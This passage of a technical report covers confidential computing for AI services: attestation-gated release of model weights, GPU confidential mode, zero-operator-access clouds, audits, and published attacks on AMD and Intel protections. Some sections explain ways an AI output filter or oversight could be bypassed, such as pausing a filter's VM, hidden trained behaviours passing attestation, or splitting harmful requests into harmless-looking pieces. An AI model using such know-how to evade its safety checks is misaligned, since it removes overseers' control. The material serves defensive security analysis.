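If the hypervisor tries to write to page 502, the processor looks up the page's owner and blocks the write. The hypervisor might instead change guest A's address map so that address 8 leads to page 502. The table's entry for page 502 lists address 7, so the processor blocks the access and A never receives the wrong data. The table is stored in ordinary memory, so it also has entries for its own pages, which prevent the hypervisor from changing them.

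On AMD chips, a security processor fills in the table that these rules depend on. This small, separate processor inside the chip runs only firmware signed by AMD, and it also starts guests and signs attestation reports. TDX relies on Intel-signed software that runs on the main cores rather than on a separate processor, and sits between the hypervisor and the guests.

### A signed report from the processor

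The host's administrator could start an ordinary virtual machine and tell the developer that it is a confidential one. Attestation lets the developer check that the machine is confidential before sending it anything secret.

The report mainly contains a measurement, here a hash of the guest's initial memory. The security processor computes it while starting the guest, as Dohrmann explains in *All Your Secrets Belong To Us* (2024). Changing one byte of the initial software changes the hash. The initial memory often holds only the first programs to run, so these must check or measure whatever they load next, as in measured boot.

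The report also contains a nonce, a random number that the developer's server picks for a single exchange. Without one, the host could save a genuine report, start an altered guest and send the old report again. With a 256-bit nonce, the chance that an old report contains the right one is negligible.

Each processor signs its reports with its own key. The developer can't know every processor's key, so the manufacturer vouches for them with a chain of certificates. The certificate for the processor's key is signed with a higher key, and so on up to the manufacturer's root key. The developer's server must hold its own copy of the root certificate, because a host that could supply the root could forge the whole chain. According to *EnclaveX*, a small protected program on the host of a TDX machine signs the report with a key covered by an Intel certificate.

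### Deciding whether to release the weights

Suppose a developer stores 140 GB of encrypted weights on a cloud provider's disks. The provider's staff can copy the file, but they can't use it without a 32-byte key, which the developer keeps on a key server elsewhere. A new guest gets the key in five steps:

1. The guest creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in its encrypted memory.
2. The key server sends the guest a nonce.
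3. The guest asks for an attestation report that includes a hash of the nonce and its public key. Reports have a field for data that the guest chooses.
4. The key server checks the report against a list of conditions.
5. If every condition holds, the key server encrypts the weight key with the guest's public key and sends it. Only that guest can decrypt it.

| Condition | What could happen without it |
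|---|---|
| Every signature leads to the manufacturer's root certificate, and the manufacturer hasn't revoked any certificate in the chain | The host writes its own report for an unprotected machine |
| The nonce is the one the server just sent | The host reuses an old report |
| The measurement is on a list of approved ones | A guest with an extra login, or without the output filter, gets the weights |
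| The guest's settings forbid debugging | The host asks the processor to decrypt the guest's memory |
| The processor's firmware is recent enough | The host exploits a flaw that the manufacturer has already fixed |
| The report covers the guest's public key | Someone between the guest and the server substitutes their own key |
| The GPU has passed its own attestation in confidential mode | The guest loads the weights into a GPU whose memory the host can read |

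The firmware condition is necessary because the host's administrator decides whether to install updates. Google's researchers found that an attacker could load malicious microcode (the processor's low-level code). AMD then released a fix and let guests confirm through attestation that the host had installed it. AMD derives each processor's signing key partly from its firmware version, so a processor running old firmware can't sign a report that lists a newer version.

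The list of approved measurements is as sensitive as the weights, because anyone who can add an entry can approve their own program. Changes to the list should therefore require multi-party approval. *EnclaveX* runs its key service in a protected environment, so that users can attest the service before they give it any secrets. However, even an honest key server can't take back a key it has released. If the developer removes a measurement from the list, guests that already hold the key can keep using it until they stop running.

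### Extending the protection to a GPU

A GPU must hold weights unencrypted in its own memory to calculate with them, so a confidential virtual machine alone would protect the weights only until they left the main processor. NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but published few details of how it works. Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the design by recording the exchanges between NVIDIA's drivers and an H100 and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents.

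In confidential mode, the GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory that the host can't read. Once a program on the GPU has used this region, the hardware blocks the program from accessing any memory outside it, so a faulty or malicious program can't simply copy the weights out.

Data reaches the GPU's protected region through a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can read and change. The guest encrypts the data before putting it in the buffer, and the GPU decrypts it inside the protected region. When the GPU starts, it and the driver in the guest agree on a master secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different channels and directions. Each channel keeps a counter that changes with every message, so a replayed message fails the check.

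The host can try to install altered firmware on the GPU, so every stage of startup checks a signature. Code built permanently into the GPU checks the firmware of the GPU's first security processor, and on some boards an external chip checks it too. That processor then verifies the firmware of a second processor, which manages the GPU. The second processor starts a third, which NVIDIA designed for confidential computing.

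GPU attestation works much like processor attestation. NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each GPU, and the GPU combines it with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports. A program in the guest checks a chain of five certificates, then compares up to 64 measurements with reference values from NVIDIA. It also uses an NVIDIA online service to check whether any of the certificates has been revoked, so a new guest may be unable to complete attestation if that service is down.

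### What the host can still reach on an H100

Normally, the host's administrator can read and change the GPU's control registers through a 16 MB range of addresses. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks most of this access. To see how much it blocks, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the entire range, four bytes at a time, in both modes.

| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
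|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall cut the number of fields that returned values from about 333,000 to 1,042. NVIDIA hasn't documented what those 1,042 fields are for, and Gu and colleagues ask it to explain them. Some may be harmless readings that the host needs to manage the GPU.

The true number of exposed registers could be higher, because a readable register that contained zero would look the same as a blocked one. The scan also only read the registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host can write to. The firewall is an allow-list, in the sense used in the earlier section on interfaces, but outsiders can't check whether its entries are safe.

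Gu and colleagues also traced six paths by which data travels between the guest and the GPU.

| What travels | Protection they found | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's management processor, and its replies | Encrypted contents | Headers and queue positions, which the host could change to reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Encryption in both directions | Timing, which can reveal the size of a transfer |
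| Reports of memory faults | Encryption | A pointer that moves whenever a fault occurs |
| Commands that manage the memory shared by processor and GPU | Encryption for everyday commands, signatures for setup commands | The setup commands, their queue positions and their completion signals |
| Commands to erase GPU memory before reuse | Signatures but no encryption | The commands, and a completion signal that the host could fake |
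| Weights, prompts and GPU programs, through NVIDIA's CUDA software | Probably encryption | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The first five paths mostly leaked information about the traffic, such as its timing and order. This could help an attacker work out what the GPU is doing, and faked signals could disrupt it. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers and queue positions and making the timing more uniform. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

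The weights travel by the sixth path, which is the hardest for outsiders to inspect. The researchers saw the CUDA software fetch encryption keys for its transfers, which suggests that it encrypts the data, but they couldn't follow the data all the way. They also tested only one GPU at a time, because their machine didn't support confidential mode across several. The largest models need many GPUs, and the links between those GPUs also need protection.

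### The cost in speed

Encrypting every transfer slows a model down. *EnclaveX* compares an H200 in confidential mode, attached to a TDX guest, with the same GPU in an ordinary virtual machine. Both setups ran a small language model with 8 billion parameters. With one request at a time, the delay between tokens (the word fragments a model produces) was 73.9% longer in confidential mode. With 64 requests at once, it was 35.2% longer, probably because the requests share some of the fixed overhead.

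The reported throughput overhead was 62.8% for single requests and 35.0% for 64 requests. These figures fit the delays only if they are percentages of the slower, confidential server's throughput. If so, the confidential server produced about 39% fewer tokens per second with single requests and 26% fewer with 64. The delay before the first token grew by 38.3% for very short prompts but only 11.2% for prompts of 1,024 tokens.

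A larger model spends more time calculating for each token, so the relative slowdown may be smaller, but this test doesn't show by how much. If throughput falls by 26%, a company would need about 35% more servers to handle the same load. That is a substantial expense for a large service, though perhaps not for a developer that would otherwise refuse to put its weights in a customer's data centre.

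### Memory requests sent to the wrong place

SEV-SNP's designers assumed that when the security processor writes to memory, the data arrives there. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that the host could prevent this. An AMD server processor consists of several smaller chips joined by a network called Infinity Fabric, which routes each request either to memory or to a device. The motherboard's firmware sets some of these routes at startup, then makes calls that cause the security processor to lock them.

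The researchers' altered firmware skipped those calls, and the security processor didn't check for the lock. So when the security processor filled in the page-ownership table, the hypervisor could divert the writes. Setup appeared to succeed, but the table still held whatever the hypervisor had put there.

The researchers used their control of the table to switch on debugging for a guest that had already passed attestation, which let them read and change its memory. Switching it on took an average of 1.59 milliseconds over 1,006 trials. They could also start an altered guest and make its report show the approved guest's measurement, which worked every time. A key server would have sent the altered guest the key to the weights.

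Schlüter and colleagues tested a Zen 5 processor from AMD's EPYC 9005 series and reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published on 14 April, describes the flaw as affecting some Zen 5 products, but also lists fixes for the older 7003, 8004 and 9004 series. AMD released fixes for all four series, including the 9005, between 26 November and 15 December 2025. The bulletin gives the minimum firmware version that a key server should require for each series, so a developer can refuse to send keys to an unpatched host.

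AMD scored the flaw 5.9 out of 10 for severity. The scoring system rates attacks lower if they require administrator privileges, which makes sense on an ordinary server, where the administrator could do the same damage without the flaw. But SEV-SNP exists to stop the host's administrator, so the score understates the harm to customers who rely on it. Schlüter and colleagues also point out that cloud providers have to learn of such flaws before their customers do, even though the provider may be the attacker.

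Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by the board manufacturer, which would have blocked the altered version. But SEV-SNP doesn't depend on this check, and cloud providers often use custom boards. The researchers propose that the security processor confirm that the lock is set, or set it, before filling in the table.

The same research group has found other attacks that exploit Infinity Fabric. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* describes BreakFAST, which works on Zen 4 and Zen 5 and diverts the security processor's requests to registers that control the chip. stack.watch's *Hardware* (2026) attributes one of the underlying flaws to another missing lock, and the firmware versions it lists as safe include the ones that fixed Fabricked.

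*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) attacked the assumption that the security processor and the main cores always work with the same data. A core often keeps recent data in its cache, a small fast memory, before writing it to main memory. The hypervisor could change a setting so that the security processor ignored the caches and used outdated data. The attack needed no altered firmware and worked every time on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors tested. AMD accepted the flaw as within SEV-SNP's scope and issued an advisory.

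*Mior* (2026), published in September, describes another routing attack, which redirects the security processor's reads and writes from memory to a device that the attacker controls. The security processor's startup checks pass, but the protections in the real memory are never set up. The host can then read and change a guest's memory or forge its attestation report. According to Khandelwal, in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, the attacker needs control of both the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware. The researchers demonstrated the attack in laboratory tests on AMD EPYC processors.

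All four attacks exploit a design from a time when the firmware and hypervisor were trusted. AMD later removed them from the trusted computing base, but left them able to change the settings that control how the chip's parts communicate. The overview warns that these settings are spread across dozens of components and are too complex to test exhaustively, so there may be more such flaws.

It is hard to judge whether Intel's design is safer than AMD's. Intel's signed code checks the firmware's settings at startup, but Schlüter and colleagues couldn't test those checks because Intel hasn't documented them. A Google review that considered malicious firmware found no weakness in TDX, though the reviewers complained about missing specifications and source code. AMD publishes more of its code, which makes its processors easier to study, so the larger number of known attacks on them doesn't prove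 they are weaker.

### Attacks through the processor itself

*RMPocalypse* (2025) attacks SEV-SNP without using the memory routes, by exploiting the period when the security processor is still setting up the page-ownership table. The table can't fully protect itself until its entries are in place, and a single write before then is enough to defeat it. The attack works on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, all the AMD generations that support SEV-SNP.

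StackWarp resembles Plundervolt, the voltage attack on Intel's enclaves, because it uses a processor setting that the designers left under the host's control. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that researchers at the German institute CISPA found an undocumented control bit that lets the host disturb a guest's stack pointer, the value that tells a program where to find its working data. The researchers could make a guest run code of their choice, or recover a secret signing key from one faulty signature. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and released microcode updates in July and October 2025. The attack needs a second thread running on the same core as the guest, so the researchers advise turning off simultaneous multithreading for the most sensitive guests.

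*SKYFALL* describes a way to recover a guest's data from traces the guest leaves in a core's cache. The host does not need to break the encryption, because data in the cache is unencrypted. AMD has assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-40671.

### Connections that end at another machine

Attestation can fail even when every processor works as designed. A customer who wants to send a private prompt to an AI service checks an attestation report and opens a connection with TLS, the protocol that secures websites. The customer then assumes that the report describes the machine at the other end of the connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) warns that the report and the connection's certificate can both be valid and still belong to different machines.

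An attacker might run an altered service on machine X and have access to an approved service on machine G. When the customer asks X for a report, X forwards the request to G and returns G's genuine report. The customer's new nonce doesn't prevent this, because G includes it in the report. *PRA-TLS* (2026) calls this a relay attack and requires proof that the report comes from the machine and program taking part in the session.

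The usual defence is to include something specific to the connection in the report, such as a hash of the server's certificate. *TEE Anchor* (2026) contrasts this with weaker designs that include only a nonce. In the key server example, the report includes a hash of the guest's public key. If X forwarded G's report, the server would encrypt the weight key with G's public key, and X couldn't decrypt it.

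Certificates give less protection if many machines share one. An attacker who steals the private key for a shared certificate may be able to divert customers' connections to another machine. *TEE Anchor* considers this dangerous mainly when the attacker can physically tamper with the new machine. The new machine's processor and software may be genuine, so its report passes every check even while the attacker reads its memory with a probe. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) places physical attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protections.

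*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* proposes TLSLatch, which ties the attestation report to the current connection without changes to the application or its certificates. *TEE Anchor* proposes proving that the machine belongs to a particular organisation, one that keeps attackers away from its hardware. This would reveal whether a connection had been diverted to a stranger's laboratory. But the organisation may be the cloud provider that the customer hoped not to have to trust, and the customer would again depend on how well it guards its buildings.

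### Powers that remain

The host's administrator can still pause a guest, deny it processor time or cut its network connection. Gu and colleagues exclude such attacks from the scope of confidential computing, but the attacks can affect safety as well as service. Suppose the output filter runs in its own virtual machine, and the model's program releases an answer unchecked if the filter doesn't reply within a second. The administrator can disable the filter by pausing its virtual machine, without accessing any protected memory. To prevent this, the program should withhold any answer the filter hasn't checked. The administrator can also block log entries on their way to another server, so a carefully designed program would stop answering when the log server doesn't confirm receiving them.

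Encryption against the host also does not restrict root in the guest, or a Kubernetes administrator who can run commands there. *EnclaveX* therefore measures the AI application separately, releases keys only to it, and disables the guest's memory-dumping functions. These additions caused no measurable slowdown beyond that of the confidential machine itself, though some of the paper's authors work for the company that sells the underlying software.

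Approved software can also be unsafe. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes a trusted computer as one that aims to guarantee that a correctly built program runs as instructed. If the approved filter has a flaw, such as accepting "not a number" as its threshold, attestation will still confirm that the host is running the filter unaltered. The measurement of the initial memory also doesn't cover a system prompt or threshold that the guest fetches later, so the approved program has to check those itself, with the same kind of signatures and counters that protect updates. A model with a hidden behaviour from its training will pass all these checks if the developer has approved its weights.

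## Can an AI service run with no administrator login?

Encrypting a virtual machine's memory keeps out the host's administrator, but not anyone with root access inside the virtual machine. A more drastic approach is to build servers that nobody can log in to. Amazon does this for the servers that host its cloud, and Apple does it for the servers that run its larger AI models. Their staff can still operate the service, but only through functions the designers chose in advance.

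### AWS Nitro

On an ordinary cloud server, the main processor runs the customers' virtual machines along with the provider's software for networking, storage and management. AWS's Nitro System, which dates from 2017, moves the provider's functions onto separate cards with their own processors. The only provider software left on the main processor is a small hypervisor, which doesn't need an administrator account.

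According to AWS, no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Maintenance staff, including those with the highest privileges, can use only a limited set of administrative calls. AWS authenticates, authorises and logs every call, and none gives access to customer data.

These limits apply to AWS, not to its customers. A developer that runs a chatbot on a Nitro machine still has root access in its own virtual machine, so its engineers can read prompts there or change the output filter.

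AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access* describes a similar design for the company's managed Kubernetes service. AWS staff can't log in to the machines that control a customer's cluster. They troubleshoot with calls on an allow-list, and several people must approve any change to those calls, so one engineer can't alone add a call that reads customer data. Customers who turn on audit logs can see what AWS staff do through the cluster's interface.

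### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone's own processor. Apple develops and operates the service, so removing the administrator login restricts its own staff. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains why the company wanted no emergency ("break-glass") access. It is very hard to limit what an administrator does with a shell during an outage, and even a well-meant backup could copy users' data.

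Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, called nodes, have no remote shell or debugging tools. Staff can't add these later, because a node runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that node, and nobody can add to that approved code while the node is running. Nodes also lack a general logging program, and only log entries and metrics that Apple has defined and reviewed beforehand can leave them. A node deletes a user's data after answering, and each restart changes the disk's encryption keys, making anything left on the disk unreadable.

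The user's device enforces part of the design. A request goes through five steps:

1. The device asks for available nodes. Its message passes through another company's relay, which hides the device's internet address, and carries a single-use credential that proves the request is legitimate without identifying the user.
2. Apple's load balancer, which spreads work across the nodes, replies with a small group of them.
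3. The device checks each node's certificate and attestation report. It rejects any node whose software doesn't match a release in a public transparency log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only the remaining nodes can decrypt it.
5. One node decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.

The check in step 3 prevents Apple's staff from quietly installing a version with a shell, because the altered software would have a different measurement and devices wouldn't send it anything. Apple could add the altered release to the log, but it promises to publish every production release within 90 days of its log entry, or sooner if an update replaces it. A harmful release could therefore serve users for up to 90 days before outsiders could examine it.

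The relay and the small group of nodes protect users if an attacker takes over a few nodes, for example by tampering with the hardware. Suppose there are 10,000 nodes, and ten of them, chosen effectively at random, can decrypt each request. An attacker with one node could then decrypt 0.1% of requests. The attacker would need about 670 nodes for an even chance of decrypting a particular request, since 1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. If one person sent 1,000 requests, a single compromised node would have a 63% chance of being able to decrypt at least one, but the attacker wouldn't know who sent it unless the text revealed it.

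### Apple's servers in Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would run some PCC requests on Google Cloud, where Google's staff maintain the machines. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the main components are Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices trust only software that Apple has approved.

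Apple uses more than encrypted memory to keep Google's administrators out. It includes the host's firmware and operating system in the trusted computing base, and says its rules on published software and privileged access cover them too. This is a sensible precaution because researchers have often broken into confidential virtual machines through the host's firmware or hypervisor.

For components that could leak user data if an attacker took them over, attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. As with human approvers, this helps less if the two share a weakness. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, which makes it harder to slip in a tampered machine.

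Apple said the service would move gradually towards its full set of protections during a summer preview, but did not say which were missing at first. In the same week, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), both at Google, wrote that the platform already met Apple's goals for security and transparency. In July, InfoQ (2026) still described the service as a preview. Apple had promised to publish the software and give researchers access to live nodes, but the updated security guide and the details of the research programme were not due until later in the year. Until they appear, outsiders have little basis for judging how complete the protections are.

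### Google's and WhatsApp's versions

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on users' phones. Requests pass through confidential virtual machines on AMD processors before they reach Google's AI accelerators, called TPUs. Google has disabled shell access on the TPU servers, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

WhatsApp's Private Processing can summarise a user's unread messages. WhatsApp normally encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them, but a model needs the readable text. Meta (2025) therefore runs the models in confidential virtual machines, and the user's phone checks their attestation against a ledger that another company keeps.

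The security company NCC Group examined both services and reported its findings in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) and *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025), which covers WhatsApp. Meta also hired a second company, Trail of Bits, for a 12-week review, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). Google has since published a tamper-proof record of its server software, as reported in Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026).

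| | Private AI Compute | Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can still do | Use a restricted list of administrative commands; read error logs after automatic redaction; approve new software | Run the host machines; read the logs and metrics that leave the protected machines; sign and install new software |
| What outsiders can check | A public record of the server software | Signed records of software images and hashes of the models' instructions, in a log kept by Cloudflare; some of the code is not public |
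| Who audited it | NCC Group, 100 person-days, for Google | NCC Group, 115 person-days, and Trail of Bits, both for Meta |
| What NCC Group left out | The AMD-based computing platform and the phone apps | The services and procedures of Cloudflare, AMD, NVIDIA and Fastly (which runs the relay that hides users' addresses) |
| Whom users must still trust | Google as a whole | Meta, and its partners not to collude with it |

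Google has two lists of administrative commands. The broader one, for jobs such as repairs, applies only before the service loads, and the stricter one applies once the service is running. Google says that using the broader list requires a fresh installation, so it can't expose data from a running service. Anderson and colleagues considered both lists appropriate but didn't check how Google enforces them.

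They concluded that the design protects users well against a malicious employee, but not against a decision by the whole company. Google's servers recognise each other through signed tokens from a central system called Borg Prime. Google could make Borg Prime issue a false token to an altered server, which could then copy users' data elsewhere.

Anderson and colleagues consider some power of this kind unavoidable, because whoever builds the AI hardware can add a way to extract data from it. Cryptographers can compute on encrypted data, but this is practical only for simple tasks, and modern models need millions to billions of times more computation than those tasks do.

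Newer accelerators may add protection against staff. In IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026), AMD says Google's TPU 8tx is the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. The announcement doesn't mention Private AI Compute.

### What the auditors tested

AWS commissioned NCC Group's review of Nitro, which took place in the last quarter of 2022. Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, describes it as an architecture review focused on specific claims about the security of Nitro's administrative calls, including that employees cannot log in to a host and that no administrative call can reach customer content. AWS reports that NCC Group found no gaps "as a matter of design" that would compromise the claims.

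A review of this kind can reveal a call that exposes customer data by design. It doesn't establish that the code is free of flaws, that every production server matches the design, or that later changes have followed it. NCC Group reached a similar conclusion about architecture in its later review of AWS's Kubernetes service, which was also done for AWS.

Anderson and colleagues, who audited Google's service, saw more of the running system, but often with Google's help. To check that a crash wouldn't expose users' data, they watched over a shared screen while Google's staff crashed three programs. None of the programs saved a copy of its memory, but the crash tool displayed their error messages, which could include private text. Google says that its software removes everything from these messages except fixed wording, and that anyone who disabled this would leave a trace in code review. The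 auditors had to take Google's word that the messages never contain private data.

WhatsApp's auditors found more serious problems. Trail of Bits reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, and describes several in Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026):

- The service loaded some settings after the processor had measured its software. A malicious insider at Meta could have used them to add code that recorded every message, and the attestation report would still have looked correct.
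- The measurement left out the ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have invented devices with access to protected memory.
- The attestation reports contained no nonce or timestamp. An attacker who broke into one protected machine could have reused its report indefinitely.
- The app believed the version number that AMD's firmware reported for itself, so old firmware with known flaws could have passed as new.

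Bakos Lang and colleagues separately found that an attacker could have kept using old software with known flaws, because the app didn't check how recent its log entry was. Signed updates have the same rollback problem.

Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the issues Trail of Bits had found and partly fixed four. It left eight less serious ones unfixed and published its reasons. Trail of Bits concluded that the mistakes were in how Meta had used confidential computing, and that other companies would probably make them too. Removing the administrator login had left the operator many other ways to influence the machine.

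In 2026, an outside researcher found such a route into Apple's service using a simulated PCC node that Apple provides for research. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the program that sets up a node, which let an attacker write files as root during startup. The researcher used it to redirect the node's telemetry, including data about AI requests, to his own server. Apple paid him $150,000. Although nobody can log in to a node, its startup program still runs as root and takes its configuration from outside. Apple had also published the software, which made the flaw easier for an outsider to find.

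Apple commissions regular audits too, but these cover only how it sets up, checks and protects the nodes. As of July 2026, the latest audit period Apple listed had ended on 30 April, before the extension to Google Cloud.

Trail of Bits' *PCC*, based only on Apple's original announcement, praised the design but objected that Apple controls the attestation keys, so users who check Apple's servers still depend on Apple. The requirement for two independent vendors reduces this problem on Google Cloud. Trail of Bits also questioned whether outsiders could properly examine Apple's custom AI hardware, and how much code they would see. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that Apple later released a detailed security guide and research tools, which partly answers the second question.

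### Faults and misuse that nobody can see

The main drawback of these designs is that operators learn less about what is happening on their own servers. AWS admits that its staff can't investigate some rare faults on the affected machine. They have to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate test hardware, which is slower and may not work if the fault depends on unusual conditions. In Apple's design, engineers would have to put out a new release to add a measurement that nobody anticipated.

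Some faults may not show up in the permitted metrics. Trail of Bits gives the example of drift, in which users' requests gradually become less like the model's training data and its answers get worse. The servers would still appear healthy. Engineers usually find drift by looking at requests and answers, which these services prevent them from doing.

Misuse is even harder to handle. Staff at an ordinary AI service can review suspicious conversations, connect requests from the same account, and ban the user. They lose most of these abilities if the service hides both the content and the sender from them. Someone seeking help with a weapon could split the project into 20 questions that each look harmless, and nobody would see them together.

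A company can put the safety filter inside the protected environment. Google's service sends each answer through its AI Safety Modules, and WhatsApp's uses a second model, the Output Guard, to check summaries against Meta's standards. Both can block an answer without any employee reading it. But if such a filter keeps no data between requests, it checks each of the 20 questions separately. Engineers also can't read the harmful answers it missed, so they have to improve it with test cases or volunteers' data. If the company publishes the filter so that outsiders can check it, attackers can also practise against it.

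Google plans to let its service remember users across sessions, which could in principle allow a filter to factor in earlier requests. However, only the user's devices will hold the keys to this memory, and a determined attacker could probably avoid the filter by opening a new account.

The protected environment could also report only totals, such as the number of requests it blocks each hour. Totals can reveal a large change but not a single dangerous user. Suppose the service handles a million harmless requests an hour and the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of them. The total will be around 1,000, and chance will typically move it by about 32 (√1000) in either direction. Twenty blocked requests from one attacker would be too few to distinguish from that variation. A campaign with 500 would stand out, but the total wouldn't show who was behind it or what they wanted. The total also excludes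 harmful requests that the filter fails to recognise.

Services can also limit how much each person uses them without tracking what they ask. WhatsApp's credential server identifies the user and issues a limited number of anonymous tokens. The server that later accepts a token can check that it is valid but not who received it. This slows down anyone who sends huge numbers of requests. It can't single out a person who sends a few dangerous ones, because the server that identifies users has no access to the content of their requests.

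### Harmful changes that the company approves

Controls that hide users' data from staff can also help keep the AI system safe, though the two goals are different. An engineer who wanted to weaken the output filter on a PCC node couldn't edit the running program, because the node has no shell, and devices would reject a node running an unapproved version. The change would have to go through Apple's process for approving releases.

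Nothing in the design stops Apple itself from approving a weaker filter. Apple would sign the release and add it to the log, and every device would accept it. Users' prompts would remain as private as before, but the model might help with things it used to refuse. In NCC Group's view, WhatsApp's users likewise have to trust Meta to guard its signing keys and not to put malicious behaviour into the parts of the system whose code isn't public.

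The public log makes such a change harder to hide. Cloudflare's log for WhatsApp includes hashes of the instructions given to the models, so an employee who changed a system prompt, as happened with Grok, would leave a public entry. But outsiders would need the text, not just its hash, to judge whether the change is harmful. Weights are harder to judge even when public, because nobody can reliably tell from them whether a model has acquired a hidden behaviour.

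The audits don't fill this gap. All seven assurances that Bakos Lang and colleagues assessed for WhatsApp concern users' control over the service and the protection of their data, not whether the Output Guard blocks the right answers. Apple's auditors give no opinion on the company's AI services.

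## What can be kept from someone who holds the hardware?

A company can take away its staff's logins, but someone still has a key to the server room. A person with physical access can connect a device to the wiring between the machine's chips and read or change the signals. This doesn't require an account, so it leaves nothing in an access log. An owner who keeps the machine at home can spend months on the attack.

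The most exposed wiring in a server runs between the processor and its memory modules, which plug into sockets. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its socket and carries the signals between them. A passive interposer only reads these signals, while an active one interferes with them. Earlier work had estimated that a passive setup cost around $170,000, which made the attack easy to dismiss as impractical outside a laboratory.

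### TEE.fail and repeatable encryption

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues published *TEE.fail*, an attack that uses a passive interposer for DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. They built the interposer for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand equipment.

Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. Someone listening to memory traffic can't decrypt those bytes directly but can see when a value recurs. Suppose a program writes one value to a memory address when the output filter blocks an answer and another when it lets the answer through. An attacker can send a request that the filter is certain to block, record the encrypted bytes, and recognise later blocks when the same bytes appear.

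The researchers used this weakness to attack the Intel program that signs a machine's attestation reports. Each time the program signs something, a secret number determines which entries it looks up in a table. By recognising the encrypted entries, they worked out the machine's attestation key from a single signing operation. The machine had all of Intel's updates and counted as fully trusted.

With that key they could sign a report describing any software running on any computer, even one with no protection. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a June 2026 post by an engineer at Ritual, whose blockchain network relies on this hardware. A developer's key server would accept a forged report that listed the approved measurements.

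Chuang and colleagues bypassed GPU attestation in two applications by presenting a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer. Neither application checked that the processor's report and the GPU's report came from the same machine, so both accepted the report and ran their work unprotected. One was a front end for a language model, and its users would have believed that their prompts were private.

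AMD's newest processors have a feature that hides a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor. Chuang and colleagues still extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on one of these processors. The feature restricts only reads by software, so it did not stop their interposer, a device that reads data directly from the memory bus.

### DDRop and missing writes

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an active interposer whose parts cost $159, not counting labour and development. The interposer makes a memory module discard chosen writes and hides the resulting error from the processor. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor keeps using it.

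The missing guarantee is freshness, which means that the processor always reads the last value it wrote to an address. Suppose engineers lower an output filter's threshold from 0.85 to 0.70 after an incident. If an attacker could drop that write, the filter would keep using 0.85, and no check on the encryption would reveal it.

On Intel's TDX, the researchers mounted a more powerful attack, which worked every time and let the attacker's own guest reach any physical address in the machine. Each guest has a table that translates its addresses into physical ones, and only Intel's signed software may edit it. When that software adds a page to the table, it first fills the page with empty entries. The interposer dropped those writes, so the page kept whatever the attacker had left in that memory, and the processor treated the leftovers as genuine entries.

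The researchers could then overwrite their own guest's launch measurement with that of an approved program, so that an altered guest passed attestation. They could also switch on debugging for somebody else's guest by scrambling its encrypted settings. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, so at least one of five would succeed about 97% of the time. Afterwards they restored the original settings, and the victim's attestation status looked normal.

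The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe memory traffic and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. DDRop runs at full speed. The attacker needs control of the host's software and one brief visit to install the interposer, and does everything else remotely. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited than on Intel's TDX.

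### Why large memories leave freshness out

Processors can add integrity tags and counters to plain encryption. An integrity tag is a short code computed from a block of data with a secret key, so nobody without the key can alter the block and produce a matching tag. A counter goes up each time the processor writes to the block, and the processor uses its value in computing both the encrypted data and the tag.

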